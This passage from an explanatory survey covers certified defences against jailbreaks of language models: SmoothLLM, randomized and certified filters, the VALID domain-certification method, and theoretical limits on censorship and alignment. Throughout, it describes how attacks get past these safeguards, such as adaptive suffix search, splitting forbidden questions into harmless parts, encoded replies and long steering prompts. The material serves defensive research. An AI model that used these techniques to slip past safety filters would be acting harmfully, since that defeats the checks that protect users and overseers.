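success rate ≈ 0.292 · e^(−0.376k) + 0.013.

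This gives about 4% at six changes and never falls below 1.3%. They therefore propose the weaker assumption that an attack succeeds with probability at most ε after k or more changes.

In their worked example, a prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and SmoothLLM changes 24. At least six of the changes fall in the suffix about 98% of the time. With ε = 0.05, each copy then resists the attack with a probability of at least

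0.98 × 0.95 ≈ 0.93,

and a vote among ten copies gives a safe reply more than 99.9% of the time.

This figure is only as reliable as ε, which is an average over known attacks. If one suffix in 20 survived almost any set of changes, the average would still be 5%, but voting would not stop that suffix. An attacker could search for such suffixes. Kumarappan and Mehrotra assume an attacker who doesn't adapt to the random copies, and acknowledge that their curves may not apply to other attacks or models. Their result is closer to a forecast based on past attacks than to a proof about all suffixes of a given length.

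SmoothLLM is less effective against attacks that don't rely on a fragile suffix. It cut GCG's success rate to below 1%, but only halved PAIR's on Vicuna and GPT-4. It also reduces performance on ordinary tasks. With 20 copies and 5% of characters changed, Llama 2's accuracy on a test of everyday physical reasoning fell from 76.7% to 70.3%. SmoothLLM usually needs at most 20 runs per prompt, while smoothing for image systems needs hundreds or thousands per picture.

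### Measuring both sides of the bracket

Chen and colleagues worked on both sides of the bracket for language models. To find the worst case from the attacker's side, they built a stronger version of GCG that optimises a suffix against the whole defended system, including any filter. They also made sure that the finished suffix would be split into the same tokens the search had chosen, since an extra space can change how text is split. Without this step, the attack's success rate against one defended model fell from 88% to 9%.

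Against four defences that involve no randomness, the attack reduced refusals to at most 2% of replies. Against three randomised defences, including SmoothLLM, 62% to 88% of replies were still refusals. Chen and colleagues don't take these higher figures as evidence of safety, because randomness made attacks harder to find without removing them. A suffix of 20 tokens is long enough to change what a request appears to mean, and the researchers found by hand that telling the model not to answer could make one of the randomised filters label a harmful request safe. The test also identified refusals by matching phrases, which can overstate an attack's success.

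For the other side of the bracket, they certified filters that read randomly altered versions of a prompt. One type of filter hides each token with probability h. If an attacker replaces d tokens, a hidden version of the new prompt matches one of the original only when all d replaced tokens are hidden, which happens with probability hᵈ. If the filter flags a share p of the original's hidden versions, it must flag at least

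p − (1 − hᵈ)

of the altered prompt's. With h = 0.1 and two replaced tokens, the overlap is only 1%. A filter that flagged 99.9% of the original's versions would be certain to flag just 0.9% of the new ones.

A majority vote is therefore useless here. Chen and colleagues instead label a prompt harmful if the filter flags more than 0.0046% of its altered versions, or about one in 22,000. This threshold makes sense only if the filter almost never flags a harmless prompt. They chose the threshold after testing 100,000 altered versions of each prompt in a harmless set, but didn't check it on a separate set. Raising it to 10% reduced the average certified radius to zero.

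With the low threshold, a filter based on GPT-4o, which replaced tokens at random instead of hiding them, was certified against an average of 2.02 token replacements anywhere in a harmful request. In a separate test, the researchers added padding to the end of each request and considered replacements only after the first ten tokens. A filter based on Llama 3 8B had an average radius of 6.41 in that test. This figure can't be compared directly with erase-and-check's 20 tokens because it isn't the length of a suffix that an attacker could add.

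The first figure is small partly because the requests are short. Chen and colleagues judged by hand how many tokens an attacker could replace in each request before its harmful meaning might disappear, and the average was 2.12. A much larger certified radius would require the filter to flag prompts that were no longer harmful. But when they lengthened each request by repeating it five times, the estimate rose to 14.60 replacements, while the certified radius for Llama 3 with random replacement reached only 6.62. Random changes are equally likely to affect any word, so they often remove the few words that show the request is harmful.

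The proofs don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, or very long prompts. They also need a million altered versions of each request. The full set of tests, with 50 requests for each type of filter, took about two weeks on eight high-end graphics processors.

### A bound that holds for every prompt

All these certificates start from a given prompt and limit how far the attacker may move from it. Red teaming has no such limit, so a matching guarantee has to concern the output. Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025), in *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, provide one for chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as answering medical questions. For a given unwanted reply y, they want a number ε such that

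probability of y given x ≤ ε, for every possible prompt x.

Their method, VALID, adds a second language model, called the guide, which they train only on text about the permitted subject. The guide never sees the user's prompt. VALID works as follows:

1. The main model L writes a reply y of n tokens.
2. VALID calculates L(y | x), the probability that the main model gave to this reply, and G(y), the probability that the guide gives to the same text.
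3. It accepts the reply if L(y | x) ≤ 2ᵏⁿ · G(y), where k sets how strict the test is.
4. Otherwise the main model tries again, up to T times in all, and then the system declines to answer.

The proof is short. On a single attempt, the system either rejects y or produces it with probability L(y | x), which step 3 keeps below 2ᵏⁿ · G(y). With T attempts, the total can be at most T times as large:

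probability of y given x ≤ T · 2ᵏⁿ · G(y).

The prompt x doesn't appear on the right-hand side, so no suffix, role-play or long conversation can raise the limit.

Suppose k = 5, T = 1 and the reply has 20 tokens. If the guide gives the tokens of an off-topic reply an average probability of 0.001, the limit is (32 × 0.001)²⁰, or about 10⁻³⁰. If it gives the tokens of a medical reply an average probability of 0.05, the formula gives a number above 1, so the limit doesn't restrict that reply.

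Emde and colleagues tested this on medical questions, with Llama 3 8B as the main model and a guide about a fortieth of its size. They used answers to general-knowledge questions as the unwanted replies. To keep the probability of each one below 10⁻⁵, VALID had to reject 15% of good medical answers. On PubMedQA, a test of medical knowledge, the score fell from 73.4% to 66.7%. A limit of 10⁻¹⁰ lowered the score to 47.7%. The guide was far worse at answering the questions, so it could not have replaced the main model.

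The guarantee is weaker than it may sound because it limits the probability of each reply separately. The same harmful answer could be worded in millions of ways. If there are a million wordings, each with a probability of up to 10⁻⁵, the limits add up to 10, which doesn't restrict the total because a probability can't exceed 1. Emde and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can list all the forbidden replies or add up their limits. They check the largest limit in a sample, but a reply outside the sample might have a higher one.

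Because the guide doesn't use the prompt, VALID can also allow answers that don't fit the question. "Once a year" is a good answer about tax returns, so a tax chatbot might give it to someone who asks how often to shower. The guide may also fail to distinguish a sentence from a similar one with the opposite meaning, so VALID can keep a chatbot on its subject but probably can't make its advice safe. A general-purpose assistant would be even harder to certify, because its permitted subjects overlap with dangerous ones.

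### Harmful knowledge in harmless pieces

Both kinds of guarantee depend on being able to tell which prompts or replies are harmful. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) argue in *LLM Censorship* that this is impossible in general, because a reply may contain a computer program and no algorithm can determine what every program does. Encoded replies can also get past output filters.

A simpler attack is to split a forbidden question into permitted ones. Erase-and-check would correctly pass each question, since none is harmful alone. The attacker would get the information even though the certificate still held.

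VALID does better in some cases. A guide trained on ordinary medical text would assign a coded reply a very low probability, so the limit on the chatbot's probability of producing that reply would also be low. A chatbot that handles only tax questions would also reject harmless chemistry questions whose answers someone might combine into a dangerous recipe. But if such answers belong to the permitted subject, the guide won't assign them unusually low probabilities. A medical chatbot has to discuss doses, for example, and its certificate doesn't cover what a user learns from several answers together.

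In *Breach by a Thousand Leaks* (2024), Glukhov and other researchers propose measuring how much a set of answers helps an attacker infer forbidden information. They prove that any defence that limits this leakage must also make the model less useful. As with other dual-use requests, a model that can't tell attackers from honest users can't withhold a fact from attackers alone.

### Small probabilities and long prompts

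Wolf, Wies and colleagues (2023) raise a different objection in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, if a model has any chance of behaving in an unwanted way, a long enough prompt can make that behaviour likely.

The proof treats the model as a mixture of two sources of text, one that behaves badly and one that behaves well. The bad source starts with a small weight w. As the model reads a prompt, it in effect updates its estimate of which source it should imitate. If each sentence the attacker writes is, on average, eᶜ times as likely to come from the bad source as from the good one, then after s sentences the odds in favour of the bad source are roughly

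w / (1 − w) · e^(c·s).

If w is one in a million and c is 0.5, about 32 sentences bring the odds to nine to one. Safety training that lowered w from one in a thousand to one in a million would add only about 14 sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. Training would have to reduce w to exactly zero to prevent the behaviour at every prompt length.

The theorem applies only if the model divides into two sources in this way, the two remain distinguishable however long the prompt becomes, and the bad source keeps behaving badly after the attacker's text. Developers cannot directly check these conditions for a real chatbot. The theorem shows that a suitable prompt exists, but an attacker still has to find it and fit it within the length the model accepts.

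Erase-and-check is compatible with this result because its proof covers a suffix of only 20 tokens, while an attacker following Wolf and colleagues' argument might need dozens of sentences. VALID has no length limit, but the theorem describes a model responding by itself, and VALID discards some of that model's replies. A long prompt could make the main model almost certain to write a particular off-topic answer, but VALID would still reject that answer if the guide assigned it too low a probability. The attacker would then have to look for a different wording, or a different harmful answer, with a high enough probability under the guide.
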